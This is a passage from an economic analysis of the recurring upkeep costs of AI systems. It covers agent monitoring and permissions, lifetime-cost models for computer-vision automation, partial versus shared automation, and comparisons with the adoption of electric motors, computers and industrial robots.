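In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such changes are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities each assigned to its first piece of output. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per model every 14 months. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host, and none affected the 19 models that OpenAI served. The method can't show what changed or whether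 the answers got worse, and the hosts the team contacted did not confirm any particular change. Still, a firm that picks an open-weight model for its stability may not get it unless it runs the model itself.

### Monitoring, connections and permissions

Ordinary monitoring shows whether a program is running, but a firm that deploys an AI agent also needs to know what steps the agent took. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that users complained that Anthropic's research agent missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the agent was searching badly, choosing poor sources or failing to use its tools. They found the faults only after they started recording each step, a practice called tracing.

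Commercial monitoring products now collect these traces along with costs, delays, quality scores and users' feedback, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026). They can show that employees are using an agent less, but not why. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second model grade each answer, send the doubtful ones to an expert and spot-check a share of the rest. (How much of people's time this takes is a separate matter.)

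Connections break in more ways than in older software, because the model's interface can change as well as the firm's own systems. In October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its interface that rejects any request containing "temperature", a common setting that controls how varied the output is. Developers who build agents on ready-made frameworks have another layer to maintain. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) cites an analysis of developers' discussions about ten such frameworks, which found that changing interfaces and conflicts between software packages caused maintenance problems.

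Some failures are hard to see because the application hides the error when its model disappears. Kim found this in about 8 percent of genuine migrations. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An invoice system with the same fault might assign every bill to office supplies, and the firm might not notice until the end of the quarter.

Permissions need attention whenever staff or duties change. One team in the interviews gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, and another lets its agent read live systems but not change them. In a survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, 69 percent of the deployed agents retrieve confidential data, so an out-of-date permission could do real damage. There is very little research on the upkeep of permissions beyond these examples.

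### What the work scales with

Whether a large firm gains an advantage from its size depends on which of these jobs grow as it uses AI more.

| Work | Grows mainly with |
| --- | --- |
| Retesting prompts, maintaining test sets | Number of systems, and of separate model calls in each |
| Repairing connections, managing permissions | Number of systems, and of tools each one uses |
| Correcting errors, storing traces | Volume of use |
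| Sampling output to estimate the error rate | Number of systems |
| Following retirement notices, vetting new models | Neither (it depends on how many providers and models the firm uses) |

The upkeep in the first row can grow faster than the number of systems. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that a single question from a user may trigger separate model calls to check safety, work out what the user wants, rewrite the question, answer it and format the answer. The firm has to retest each call when the model changes. At Tursio, one query triggers 33 calls on average.

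Sampling is different because the number of cases a firm must check barely depends on how many it processes. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

cases. For an error rate near 10 percent and a margin of 3 percentage points, that comes to about 380 invoices, whether the firm handles 20,000 a year or 200,000. This tells the firm how often the system is wrong, but not which invoices are wrong. To catch individual mistakes, people have to check a share of everything, and that work does grow with volume.

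Most of the costs of this upkeep have not been measured well. The published prices mainly cover the fees for automated checks, which are low. At GPT-4.1's prices, Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking a model for changes every hour costs between $0.14 and $332 a year, depending on the method. In *Insights Generator* (2026), one automated analysis of an agent's traces cost between $5 and $44 on average, depending on the tool. Neither figure includes the cost of an engineer's time to read the result and fix the fault. Even for software development, where researchers have studied costs more closely, *ACEM* (2026) calls the size of model fees relative to labour costs an unsettled question.

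Tripathi and colleagues say that Tursio's first migration took a couple of months and later ones a couple of weeks, which is the closest thing to a figure for labour. At an assumed $75 an hour, one engineer working on nothing else would cost about $26,000 for the first migration and $6,000 for each later one. The $12,000 a year for updating in the invoice example lies between the two, but one company's recollection is weak support for it.

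## When does upkeep make automating a task unprofitable?

Upkeep can make a task unprofitable to automate even if the system costs nothing to build. In the yearly cost test, this happens when upkeep and usage together (U + R) exceed the pay saved (W), so the firm loses money every year the system runs. The number of tasks that fail this way depends largely on engineers' time, for which there are few published figures. Svanberg and colleagues give a cost for that time in computer vision, which is software that interprets images.

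Their January 2024 working paper covers custom systems, which a firm makes by further training a general image model on its own pictures. The engineering costs come from a project done before AI agents could write and repair code, so the results are best read as an estimate for that period.

### The lifetime cost formula

With the symbols simplified, the lifetime cost of a system is

C = B + D + T + Σ [ (M + K × D) / (1 + d)^t + (R + K × T) / ((1 + d) × (1 + g))^t ]

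The sum runs over the years of the system's life, from t = 0 to t = L − 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | Engineers' time to build and install the system | $1,765,000 |
| D | Data for one round of training | Depends on the task |
| T | Computing for one round of training | Depends on the task |
| M | Engineers' time for maintenance | $242,840 a year |
| K | Retrainings per year | 1 |
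| R | Running the model | At most $800 a year per full-time worker replaced |
| L | Life of the system | 5 years |
| d | Discount rate | 5 percent |
| g | Yearly improvement in computing prices | 22 percent |

B, D and T, outside the brackets, are the upfront costs. The terms inside the brackets are the yearly costs, which the formula discounts because the firm can earn a return on money it doesn't have to spend until later. A dollar of maintenance in the fifth year counts as 82 cents. Computing costs shrink faster because computing also gets cheaper.

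The firm automates if C is lower than the pay it would save over the same five years, discounted the same way. Svanberg and colleagues calculate that pay by adding 45 percent to the wage for benefits and other employment costs, then multiplying by the number of workers and the share of their job that the task takes up.

The cost of data depends on how accurate the system has to be. The researchers asked people who knew each job what error rate would make a worker lose the task. The average answer implied that a worker must be right about 92 percent of the time. The researchers then used a statistical relationship between accuracy and training data, in which halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many examples. Each example costs between nothing, if the firm already stores labelled pictures, and about $21.

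The engineering figures come from a real team of six IBM engineers and four from its client, who built the system in six months with a little help from a subject expert. The four client engineers then each spent 30 percent of their time maintaining it. That makes yearly maintenance about 14 percent of the building cost, somewhat less than the 20 percent for old IBM mainframe software.

### Where the 23 percent comes from

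Svanberg and colleagues identified 414 tasks in US non-farm businesses that computer vision could take over, such as checking products for defects. These tasks account for 1.6 percent of all pay in those businesses. The tasks that firms could profitably automate account for 23 percent of that amount, or 0.4 percent of all pay. About 36 percent of jobs include at least one of the 414 tasks, but only 8 percent include one that is profitable to automate.

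Most firms are too small to automate much of their vision work profitably. Even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of it. A company the size of Walmart would still lack the scale to automate 15 percent of its vision work profitably. Large firms have long dominated custom software, as large plants have dominated the use of factory robots. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* cites Bessen and Wang's finding that 250 firms accounted for 85 percent of US private spending on software developed in-house between 2009 and 2018.

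The researchers then changed their assumptions one at a time. They tested engineering costs 80 percent lower and twice as high, data at half and double the price, and system lifetimes of two and ten years. Engineering costs, data costs and the required accuracy mattered most, but no single change raised the share above 33 percent.

Svanberg and colleagues tried everything from no retraining to retraining every two months, and the frequency made little difference. This doesn't mean that upkeep is cheap, because retraining more often raises only the data and computing costs in their formula. The firm also pays its engineers $242,840 a year for maintenance, however often it retrains the model, and the study never varied that cost separately from the cost of building.

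Another of their tests gives a rough idea of what free maintenance would do. When they assumed that a system's work was worth twice as much as a worker's, the share of pay for vision tasks that was worth automating rose from 23 to 30 percent. For the firm's decision, doubling the value is the same as halving every cost. Engineers' maintenance is well under half the total cost, so eliminating it would help less, and the share would stay below 30 percent. In this base case, then, engineers' maintenance makes automation unprofitable for tasks that account for less than 7 percent of the pay. Most of the rest would be unprofitable even with free maintenance, because the firm couldn't recover the other costs.

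There is little evidence on whether the model predicts actual job losses. Svanberg and colleagues compared it with unemployment risk by occupation from 2010 to 2020. Vision exposure and their measure of economic attractiveness together explained 10.9 percent of the variation, hardly more than the 10.7 percent explained by an older exposure measure from Arntz and colleagues. The comparison also doesn't separate the contribution of costs from that of exposure.

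### When building gets cheap

Upkeep matters far more when the system is cheap to build. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a team of two engineers, who spend most of six months on installation and then 30 percent of their time on maintenance. This represents a situation where a general model can already do the task, or very nearly.

| | Base case | Bare-bones case |
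| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering cost to build | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Five years of maintenance, discounted | $1,104,000 | $558,000 |
| Maintenance share of engineering cost | 38% | 77% |
| Share of vision pay worth automating | 23% | 49% |

Between the two cases, the building cost falls by 91 percent and the maintenance cost by only half, so maintenance's share of the total doubles. That share would also rise in any firm that found a quicker way to build AI systems but not to maintain them. Although the bare-bones system is far cheaper, tasks that account for just over half the pay for vision work still aren't worth automating.

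The bakery whose five bakers check their ingredients by eye would save about $14,000 a year by automating that task, counting only wages of $48,000 a baker. Adding the usual 45 percent for benefits raises the saving to nearly $4,200 per baker, or $21,000 for all five. Running the model would cost at most $48 a year per baker, which barely reduces the saving.

Bare-bones maintenance costs $122,840 a year. A bakery would need to employ 30 bakers for the savings to cover that alone, or 39 to cover building the system as well. If the $48,000 in pay per baker already includes benefits, as the wording in Brookings suggests, it would need 43 to cover maintenance alone.

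In the bare-bones case, free building would lower the number of bakers needed to break even only from 39 to 30, whereas free maintenance would lower it to 9. In the base case, a bakery would need 152 bakers to cover the engineering costs alone, and would still need 94 if maintenance were free. A small bakery loses money either way, but for a bakery with 20 bakers, upkeep alone makes automation unprofitable in the bare-bones case.

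### Partial automation as the cheapest choice

Svanberg and colleagues let a firm choose only between a system as accurate as its workers and no system at all. Four of the five researchers took part in a successor, published in March 2026, that adds the choices in between. In the new model by Li and colleagues, the cost of getting a task done is

W × (1 − δ × r) + κ

W is the pay for the task when people do all of it, and δ is the part of the task that depends on sight. For example, a lorry driver who inspects a vehicle also listens to the engine, which a camera can't do. The share of the visual part that the AI takes over is r, and κ is the cost of building, maintaining and running the system. A more accurate system raises both r and κ, so the firm looks for the accuracy that minimises the combined cost of pay and the system.

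To find r, Li and colleagues measure what share of the uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a storeman has to identify which of 16 equally common parts a customer has sent back. He could do it with four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. If the AI narrows the 16 parts down to two, he needs only one question instead of four, so the AI has removed three quarters of the uncertainty and r is 0.75.

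The idea has some support from laboratory experiments of the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose in proportion to the uncertainty of a choice, but these are weak evidence about a radiologist's daily work. The calculation also leaves out any time the storeman would spend checking whether the right part is among the two that the AI has left him, which would reduce the saving.

Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size, training length and difficulty, and fitted a curve to the results to estimate how quickly accuracy gets more expensive. For a simple task with two possible answers, a small system could automate 80 percent of the visual work. A model 20 times as large, trained on four times the data for five times as many steps, could automate 91 percent. The last few percentage points cost the most, so a firm may do better to leave that work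 to people.

These invented figures show the effect for a task that is entirely visual work. Every column after the first is in millions of dollars over the system's life, and each of the last three is the system's cost plus the pay of the people who do the rest of the work.

| Work done by AI | Cost of system | Small firm (pay 0.5) | Large firm (pay 2) | Ten large firms sharing (pay 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
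| None | 0 | **0.5** | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.05 | **1.2** | 3.0 |
| 95% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | **2.1** |

The small firm does best without AI. The large firm saves most by automating 90 percent of the work, and full automation would cost it more than having people do everything. If ten such firms share one system, automating the last 10 percent is worthwhile too, because it costs an extra $1.1 million and saves $2 million in pay.

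Using data on wages and firm sizes, Li and colleagues found that firms acting alone would automate 10.8 percent of visual work, measured by pay. Of this, 8.4 percentage points would come from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, because nearly all firms are small.

The drop from 23 to 11 percent must come from changes in the inputs and in what the researchers count, because an additional choice can only make automation more attractive. It doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The researchers raised engineering costs, retrained the system six times a year instead of once, and required a worker's typical accuracy instead of the lowest tolerable accuracy. They also left out the parts of each task that don't depend on sight.

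The more frequent retraining makes upkeep a larger part of the total cost. Li and colleagues assume that the firm collects a complete new set of training pictures for every round. Over five years, its discounted spending on data is about 28 times the cost of the first set, and 96 percent of that spending is upkeep. Most of the spending on computing for training comes at the start, because they assume a thousand trial rounds during development and only six rounds a year afterwards. A firm that wants a more accurate system therefore pays more for computing at the start and more for fresh data every year.

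### One system for many firms

Whether firms share AI systems changes the results more than any other assumption in either paper. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if a single system did each task for the whole US economy, tasks accounting for 88 percent of pay for vision work would be worth automating, compared with 23 percent if each firm had its own system. Most of the gain comes from sharing within narrow industry groups. Li and colleagues get 96.7 percent for such groups and 99.6 percent for the whole economy.

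This also undermines one of the main conclusions of Li and colleagues, that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run. That conclusion holds for firms that build their own systems, but with one system for the whole economy, 95.8 of the 99.6 points are full automation. Even within industry groups, systems that only partly automate a task take over 93 percent of its visual work on average. In the model, people have very little left to do in these tasks if AI spreads mainly as a shared service.

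Some services of this kind exist, such as one that grades diamonds. But the 88 percent figure is based on comparing the cost of one system with the pay of everyone who does the task. This assumes that every employer would buy the system and that it would work equally well for all of them. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, although their task list treats the two as one task. Firms may refuse to share the images needed for training. Vendors also have to find and persuade customers, and the researchers cite a success rate as low as 20 percent for business IT sales.

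Simulations of slower growth expanded each system's scale by a fixed percentage every year. At 20 percent a year, sharing led to a large amount of automation within a decade. At 5 percent, automation took several decades to reach its full potential.

Neither calculation includes the upkeep that each customer has to pay for itself. A vendor can retrain one model for a thousand bakeries, but each bakery still has its own camera, stock records and staff who need to know what to do when the system rejects a sack of flour. In the invoice example, monitoring and integration repair came to $21,000 a year. A five-baker bakery with the same costs would use up its whole saving before paying the vendor. These local costs may be much lower for a simple camera than for an accounting system, but sharing the model among more bakeries doesn't reduce them.

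### Do general models remove the cost of building?

A firm today might skip the custom system altogether and send its pictures to a general model with a written question. Al-Hamadani (2025), in *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, worked out when this is cheaper. One option was a small program trained to find 100 kinds of object, which cost $10,800 for labelled pictures, $316 for training and $500 for hardware, and then $0.00004 per image. The other was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost nothing in advance and $0.00025 per image. The custom program becomes cheaper after

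11,616 / (0.00025 − 0.00004) ≈ 55 million images

or about 151,000 a day for a year. Few firms have that many pictures to check, so on these figures the general model nearly always wins.

Gemini was also less accurate than the custom program, at 68.5 percent against 91.2 percent. Suppose each image contains one object and correcting each mistake takes 5 cents' worth of someone's time. Gemini makes about 23 more mistakes per hundred images, which adds more than a cent to the cost of each image, so the custom program becomes cheaper after about one million images instead of 55 million. Newer general models make fewer mistakes, which would raise the break-even point again.

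A general model can save on upkeep too. Al-Hamadani tested Gemini and the custom program on 50 kinds of product that the custom program hadn't been trained on. The custom program found none of them, while Gemini was right 52.3 percent of the time. A firm that starts selling a new product can describe it to Gemini in a sentence, but the custom program would need about $108 worth of labelled pictures and another round of training.

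But these calculations leave out most of the costs that Svanberg and colleagues count. Al-Hamadani allows $300 for engineers' time, compared with $165,000 in the bare-bones case, and the formulas omit the cost of connecting the model to a firm's equipment, checking its answers or employing anyone to maintain it. One year of bare-bones maintenance costs as much as 491 million images at Gemini's price. If a firm needs even a small part of that maintenance, the choice between the two kinds of model has little effect on whether it should automate.

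Svanberg and colleagues expected the objection. They pointed out that their custom systems already start from a general model, so their costs are those of adapting it. They also gave two reasons why firms would still need to adapt general models. These models would lack private data, such as pictures of a manufacturer's own spare parts, and their progress would slow as training became more expensive. The second reason has not held up well. They acknowledged that the first is weaker for text than for images, because language models transfer better between settings and firms already have plenty of text. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not use fine-tuning.

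The objection largely holds for building costs, especially for office work, but it is much weaker for upkeep. The bare-bones case already treats data and computing as free, and if installation were free too, 77 percent of the cost would remain. A firm that rents its model avoids retraining but still has to pay for the rest of its upkeep.

### One project behind both estimates

The important number is therefore how much upkeep remains, and the evidence for it is thin. Both papers take their engineering costs from a single IBM project, which was a demand-forecasting system rather than a vision system. Li and colleagues raised the figures by 21.5 percent to allow for wage growth since early 2018, which gives $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain. Because both costs rise by the same percentage, maintenance is again 38 percent of the total, so the papers' agreement on that share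 is not independent confirmation.

The 38 percent maintenance share also depends on who did the work. IBM's engineers, who did most of the building and none of the maintenance, cost $40,000 a month each, while the client's cost about $16,700. If the client had employed six more engineers of its own instead, building would have cost about $925,000 and the maintenance share would have been 54 percent, even though upkeep would have cost the same.

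Svanberg and colleagues apply the same engineering costs to all 414 tasks, whether the system checks casings for scratches or luggage for suspicious objects. Their bare-bones team is an assumption rather than data from a second project. It implies that every system, however simple, takes up 60 percent of one engineer's time for as long as it runs. That seems high for a firm that rents a general model and uses it for one narrow task, and an engineer may also get more maintenance done per hour now that agents can do some of the work.

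The results depend heavily on the maintenance cost. In the invoice example, the budget for updating and integration repair was $25,000 a year, about a fifth of the bare-bones figure. If a bakery could maintain its camera system for that amount, it would need only six bakers to cover the upkeep instead of 30.

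## What happened when firms adopted computers and robots?

The engineering costs in both vision papers come from a single project, so it helps to look at how firms adopted earlier machines. Electric motors, computers and industrial robots all worked for years before most firms that could use them did. If maintenance caused much of that delay, AI may well spread slowly for the same reason. But if integration caused most of it, the precedents mainly show what to expect in the first few years after a firm adopts AI.

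### Electric motors in factories

Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and by 1929 electric motors provided about 78 percent, according to Devine (1983). A factory had first used an electric motor 45 years earlier.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. When factories switched to electricity, many owners at first replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

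The economist Paul David used this history to explain why measured productivity grew slowly in the 1980s even though computers were spreading quickly. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of an article he published in 1990, compares the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. David argued that factory owners had waited to electrify because it didn't pay to scrap a steam-era plant that still worked.

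Maintenance is very unlikely to have delayed the switch to separate motors, because it reduced the regular work of oiling and tightening shafts and belts. The delay also depended on buildings, which last for decades. An office that uses AI to process invoices doesn't need a new building, but it may have a fifteen-year-old accounting system that still works too well to justify replacing it.

### Computers and the work around them

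A computer maker could sell the same machine to an airline and a bank, but each customer had to work out its own booking or lending procedures before the machine was much use. In a 1996 study of large organisations moving from mainframes to networks of smaller computers, Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein called this work co-invention. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adapting a technology and a firm's activities, processes and products to each other. Economists blame it for long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity.

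Most of this investment never appears as an asset in a firm's accounts. When a wholesaler buys a computer to track stock, its accountants record the machine as an asset. If managers then spend months rewriting the ordering rules, the accountants record that time as ordinary wages, although the rules may outlast the machine. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, count such processes, along with skills, organisational structures and culture, among the things a modern economy needs for production besides capital and labour.

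In *Beyond computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggested that the total capital associated with computers, including intangible assets, may be at least five times what the usual statistics show. That would mean at least four dollars of unrecorded assets for every recorded dollar of computers. They warned that a precise number is difficult to give.

Some of the evidence for large hidden assets comes from the stock market, where investors valued firms' computers far more highly than other kinds of capital. They may have been paying for the training and new procedures that came with the computers. But well-managed firms may have bought more computers, and investors may have been paying for the management. In that case, the hidden assets are smaller than the share prices suggest.

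In the yearly cost test, most of those four dollars would count as set-up cost. Part of the spending recurs, because trained people leave and the firm must train replacements, but these estimates don't separate recurring costs from set-up costs.

Upkeep also slowed computerisation by taking up programmers' time. In the larger survey by Lientz and Swanson, fixing faults and adapting programs took about 22 percent of staff time, and new development took a little over 40 percent. Without that upkeep, the same staff could have built about 50 percent more new systems. The delay was substantial if programmers were scarce, but small if firms could hire more.

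Integration still probably slowed the spread of computers more than upkeep did, because a firm had to finish much of the integration before it gained anything, whereas upkeep reduced a gain that had already begun.

### The productivity J-curve

Unrecorded investment first lowers measured productivity, because people are busy with work that the accounts don't count as output. Measured productivity rises later, when the firm benefits from that work. Economists call this distortion the productivity J-curve.

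Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. The firm takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around new software. When they finish, everyone in production produces 5 percent more.

| Stage (invented figures) | People in production | Output per person in production | Output per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
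| During the redesign | 90 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Afterwards, no upkeep | 100 | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Afterwards, four people on upkeep | 96 | $105,000 | $100,800 |

During the redesign, the statistics understate what the firm produces, because they leave out the new procedures that ten people are writing. Afterwards they overstate its efficiency, because they count the extra output but not the procedures that made it possible.

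Integration causes the early dip in productivity, but upkeep reduces the gain for as long as the system runs. With four people on upkeep, the firm produces less than 1 percent more than it did before adopting the system, and with five it produces slightly less. A strong recovery in productivity therefore suggests that most of the early loss came from one-off work, while a weak one could mean that upkeep is expensive or that the system never helped much.

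McElheran and colleagues note that earlier research found this pattern in public US companies that invested in software and in research and development. In their own paper, they look for it inside factories that use AI.

### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on a compulsory survey that asked plant managers which kinds of AI they used in 2021 and what they used them for. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of some 28,500 plants used any AI. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so the survey covers systems such as cameras that check for defects and programs that forecast sales or predict when a machine will fail.

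The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and compared it with each plant's productivity, meaning its output relative to the labour and capital it used. After they allowed for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical distance from the average) was 1.33 percent less productive. Without those adjustments, plants with more AI produced more, but they were also larger.

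This figure could still be too low if the best-run plants adopt AI most readily, because good management would hide part of the loss. McElheran and colleagues therefore used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was an obstacle to using it. They assumed that this expertise affects a plant's productivity only through how much AI the plant uses. With this method, they estimate that the same difference in AI use lowers productivity by roughly 44 percent. They apply that figure only to marginal adopters, the plants whose use of AI depends on whether they have the expertise.

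The 44 percent is hard to believe even for them. Plants that reported no shortage of expertise used only about 8 percent more AI than the others, and the estimate is calculated by attributing the whole difference in productivity between the two groups to that small difference in AI use. Some managers may have reported no shortage only because nobody at the plant had looked into AI. Even a slight difference of this kind between the groups could produce a very large estimate. An earlier draft of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" for the J-curve, but the December 2025 draft calls its estimates part of a "collage of evidence".

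Plants that used AI bought more robots and held more half-finished goods, which factories keep as a buffer when one stage of production can't rely on the next. Much of the loss occurred at older plants, where about half of it was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as tracking production targets and regularly reviewing problems. These are mostly integration problems, which a firm may overcome.

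Many firms apparently recovered from the dip that followed AI adoption. Between 2017 and 2021, younger plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had about 2 percent more growth in output per worker. Plants without AI also seemed to benefit if their company used it elsewhere, so losses at single plants may overstate the loss to the whole company. But the growth figures cover only firms that survived. The researchers also don't know when each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

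None of these figures isolates upkeep. The 1.33 percent figure combines plants that had just installed AI with others that had been running it for years. Managers most often cited cost as what kept them from using AI (43 percent), while 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it. But "cost" could mean the purchase, the integration or the upkeep.

Plants that adopted AI cut staff in the short term, as their productivity fell. Integration costs may have kept many plants from adopting AI, but they didn't prevent job cuts at the plants that did. Over four years, firms that used more AI increased their employment by 0.8 percent, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. The survey doesn't follow individual workers, so the people hired later may not be those who lost their jobs.

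### What it costs to install a robot

The split between the machine and the work around it is clearer with robots, because firms often buy the two separately. Before a robot arm can do much, someone has to design a gripper and a holder for the parts, put up a safety cage, connect the arm to the other machines and program its movements. Specialist firms called integrators do most of this work.

People often say that integration costs several times as much as the robot. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) gives a figure of four to five times, but it comes from just one of the paper's nine interviews with robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. The interviewee, a large robot maker that also sells integration, gave no breakdown or list of projects. Most of the other companies also complained about the time and cost of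 integration, so it probably does cost more than the robot, but the ratio could be very different for a simple job.

If integration costs four to five times as much as the robot itself, the robot accounts for only 17 to 20 percent of the initial cost and integration accounts for the rest. At an assumed price of $50,000, a robot would need $200,000 to $250,000 of integration.

Integration work also continues after the line starts up. When a part breaks or the product changes slightly, manufacturers often have to call the integrator back, and the robot maker that gave the ratio described separate "re-integration" costs. One manufacturer's camera system stopped working after small changes to the parts it handled, and the manufacturer warned that a change in the factory's lighting can have the same effect. If each small change cost a tenth of the original integration, two changes a year would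 cost $40,000 to $50,000, almost the price of a new robot.

The robot arms themselves last fairly well. Two robot makers told Sanneman and colleagues that they aim for at least 16,000 hours of operation, and that some products last as long as 80,000. In a factory that runs its robots for 4,000 hours a year, that is between four and twenty years. Many robots are retired sooner. A carmaker said that throwing away all the robots from a finished production line often makes more economic sense than reusing them, because each new line needs its own integration.

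Depreciation therefore depends more on the life of the production line than on the life of the arm. With $50,000 for the robot and $225,000 for integration, a line that runs for ten years costs $27,500 a year before upkeep. If the product is discontinued after five years, the yearly cost is $55,000. Only $10,000 of that is for the robot, so a firm would save very little by moving the arm to another line.

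Integration is a one-off task, and the main obstacle to automation, for a factory that makes the same product for years, but a factory that changes its products every few months has to repeat the work so often that it becomes upkeep. A maker of power tools and appliances told Sanneman and colleagues that automating production didn't make sense unless a manufacturer planned to make many items.

### Who buys robots

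Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, used Hungarian tax records of sales between firms from 2015 to 2021 to measure how much firms depend on integrators. They identified 352 integrators from industry directories, customs data and purchases from robot makers, then looked for the integrators' customers. They counted a firm as a robot adopter if it spent more than €15,000 in a year on robots from abroad or on purchases from integrators.

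Of 3,762 firms that adopted robots, only 177 imported them directly, and the other 95 percent relied on integrators. The importers were larger, which fits the model Békés and colleagues started from, in which a firm with its own specialists has a higher fixed cost but pays less for each robot. Suppose the specialists cost $300,000, while an integrator costs $50,000 to bring in and another $50,000 for each robot. A firm that needs two robots would pay the integrator $150,000, and it would need more than five before its own specialists were cheaper.

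The purchases were large and irregular. The average purchase was 3.8 percent of the buyer's sales, and 36 percent of adopters bought only once in seven years. This looks more like one-off investment than regular spending on maintenance. But Békés and colleagues left out purchases below €15,000, and routine servicing might often cost less than that. They also couldn't separate robots from other things integrators sell, and about a third of the adopters were outside manufacturing, many of them wholesalers and retailers.

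Integrators make robots affordable for some smaller firms, but few small factories have them still. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses Census Bureau data from 2018 on about 35,000 American plants of different ages.

| Employees at the plant | Plants with robots, 2018 |
| --- | --- |
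| 1–19 | 2–4% |
| 20–99 | 8–9% |
| 100–249 | 19–20% |
| 250 or more | 26–29% |

The 2022 Economic Census shows an even wider gap, partly because it splits plants into finer groups. According to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on robotics policy, 1.6 percent of the smallest plants had robots, compared with 41 percent of those with a thousand or more workers. The average was 6.4 percent. The 2018 figure was about 10 percent, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier survey left out most very small plants.

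The exact percentages for 2022 are somewhat uncertain. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) describes the data as experimental and gives a response rate of 60 percent. In *Imputing Establishment Robotics Data*, Goldschlag, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested ways to fill in missing answers about robots and found that the results were poor for individual plants but robust for whole states and industries. The 2018 survey shows the same steep rise with size, so there is little doubt about the general pattern.

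Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that larger plants have more robots per worker, so larger plants aren't more likely to have robots simply because they have more machines and more chances to use one. The size of the plant mattered much more than the size of the company that owned it. If the main obstacle were finding money or expertise, a small plant in a large company should have had an advantage. The pattern fits a fixed cost at each site, like the one that gives vision systems a minimum viable scale.

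Integration and upkeep both include fixed costs at each site, so plant size alone can't show which of them keeps small plants from adopting robots. The interviews and the irregular purchases point mainly to integration, except at plants that often change what they make.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that areas with at least one integrator were about 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to have unusually many robots for their mix of industries. Integrators may help local factories adopt robots, but they may also set up where customers already are.

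Stieler (2026), in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year*, calls it a myth that easier-to-program robots reduce the need for integrators, because even simple robots need a risk assessment and knowledge of the process. Stieler's consultancy sells research on integrators, so it has an interest in presenting them as important. But a carmaker similarly told Sanneman and colleagues six years earlier that it had found easy-to-program arms weren't robust enough to speed up integration.

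General AI models that control robots could change this, since a worker might describe a new part to a robot instead of calling in an integrator. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, compared 324 such models with 149 requirements for industrial use, including safety, speed and the cost of integration. Even the best model met only a fraction of them. An AI model made most of the judgements from published descriptions, and experts checked a sample, so the results reflect what developers have documented more than how the robots would perform in a factory. Such a survey also dates quickly because the field is moving fast.

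### How AI differs

Firms can use office AI, such as a language model, through the computers and internet connection they already have. A robot needs equipment such as a cage, a gripper and a production line, and has to be set up for a particular workspace. Office AI is therefore more like ordinary software, which small firms use far more readily than robots.

*The Robots Nobody Bought* compares the two using another federal survey. It leaves out firms that called a technology irrelevant to their business.

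| Employees at the firm | Use robots, if relevant | Use specialised software, if relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 19% | 78% |
| 25,000 or more | 79% | 92% |

The figures for the largest firms come from few answers, and some small firms may have called robots irrelevant because they were too expensive. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that AI won't be confined to big employers the way robots have been. Size mattered for AI in factories in 2021, but so did the use of cloud computing, which firms rent over a network. The number of computers on site made no clear difference.

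Easy installation can leave more work for later, though. Robotic process automation uses scripts, not physical robots, to operate office programs by clicking and typing as a clerk would. Because the scripts use the same screens as the staff, a firm can often avoid the harder job of connecting the programs directly. But if a software supplier moves a button or renames a field, a script may stop or enter data in the wrong place, and somebody has to repair it. An AI agent that can read the screen should find a button that has moved, so this fault may become less common.

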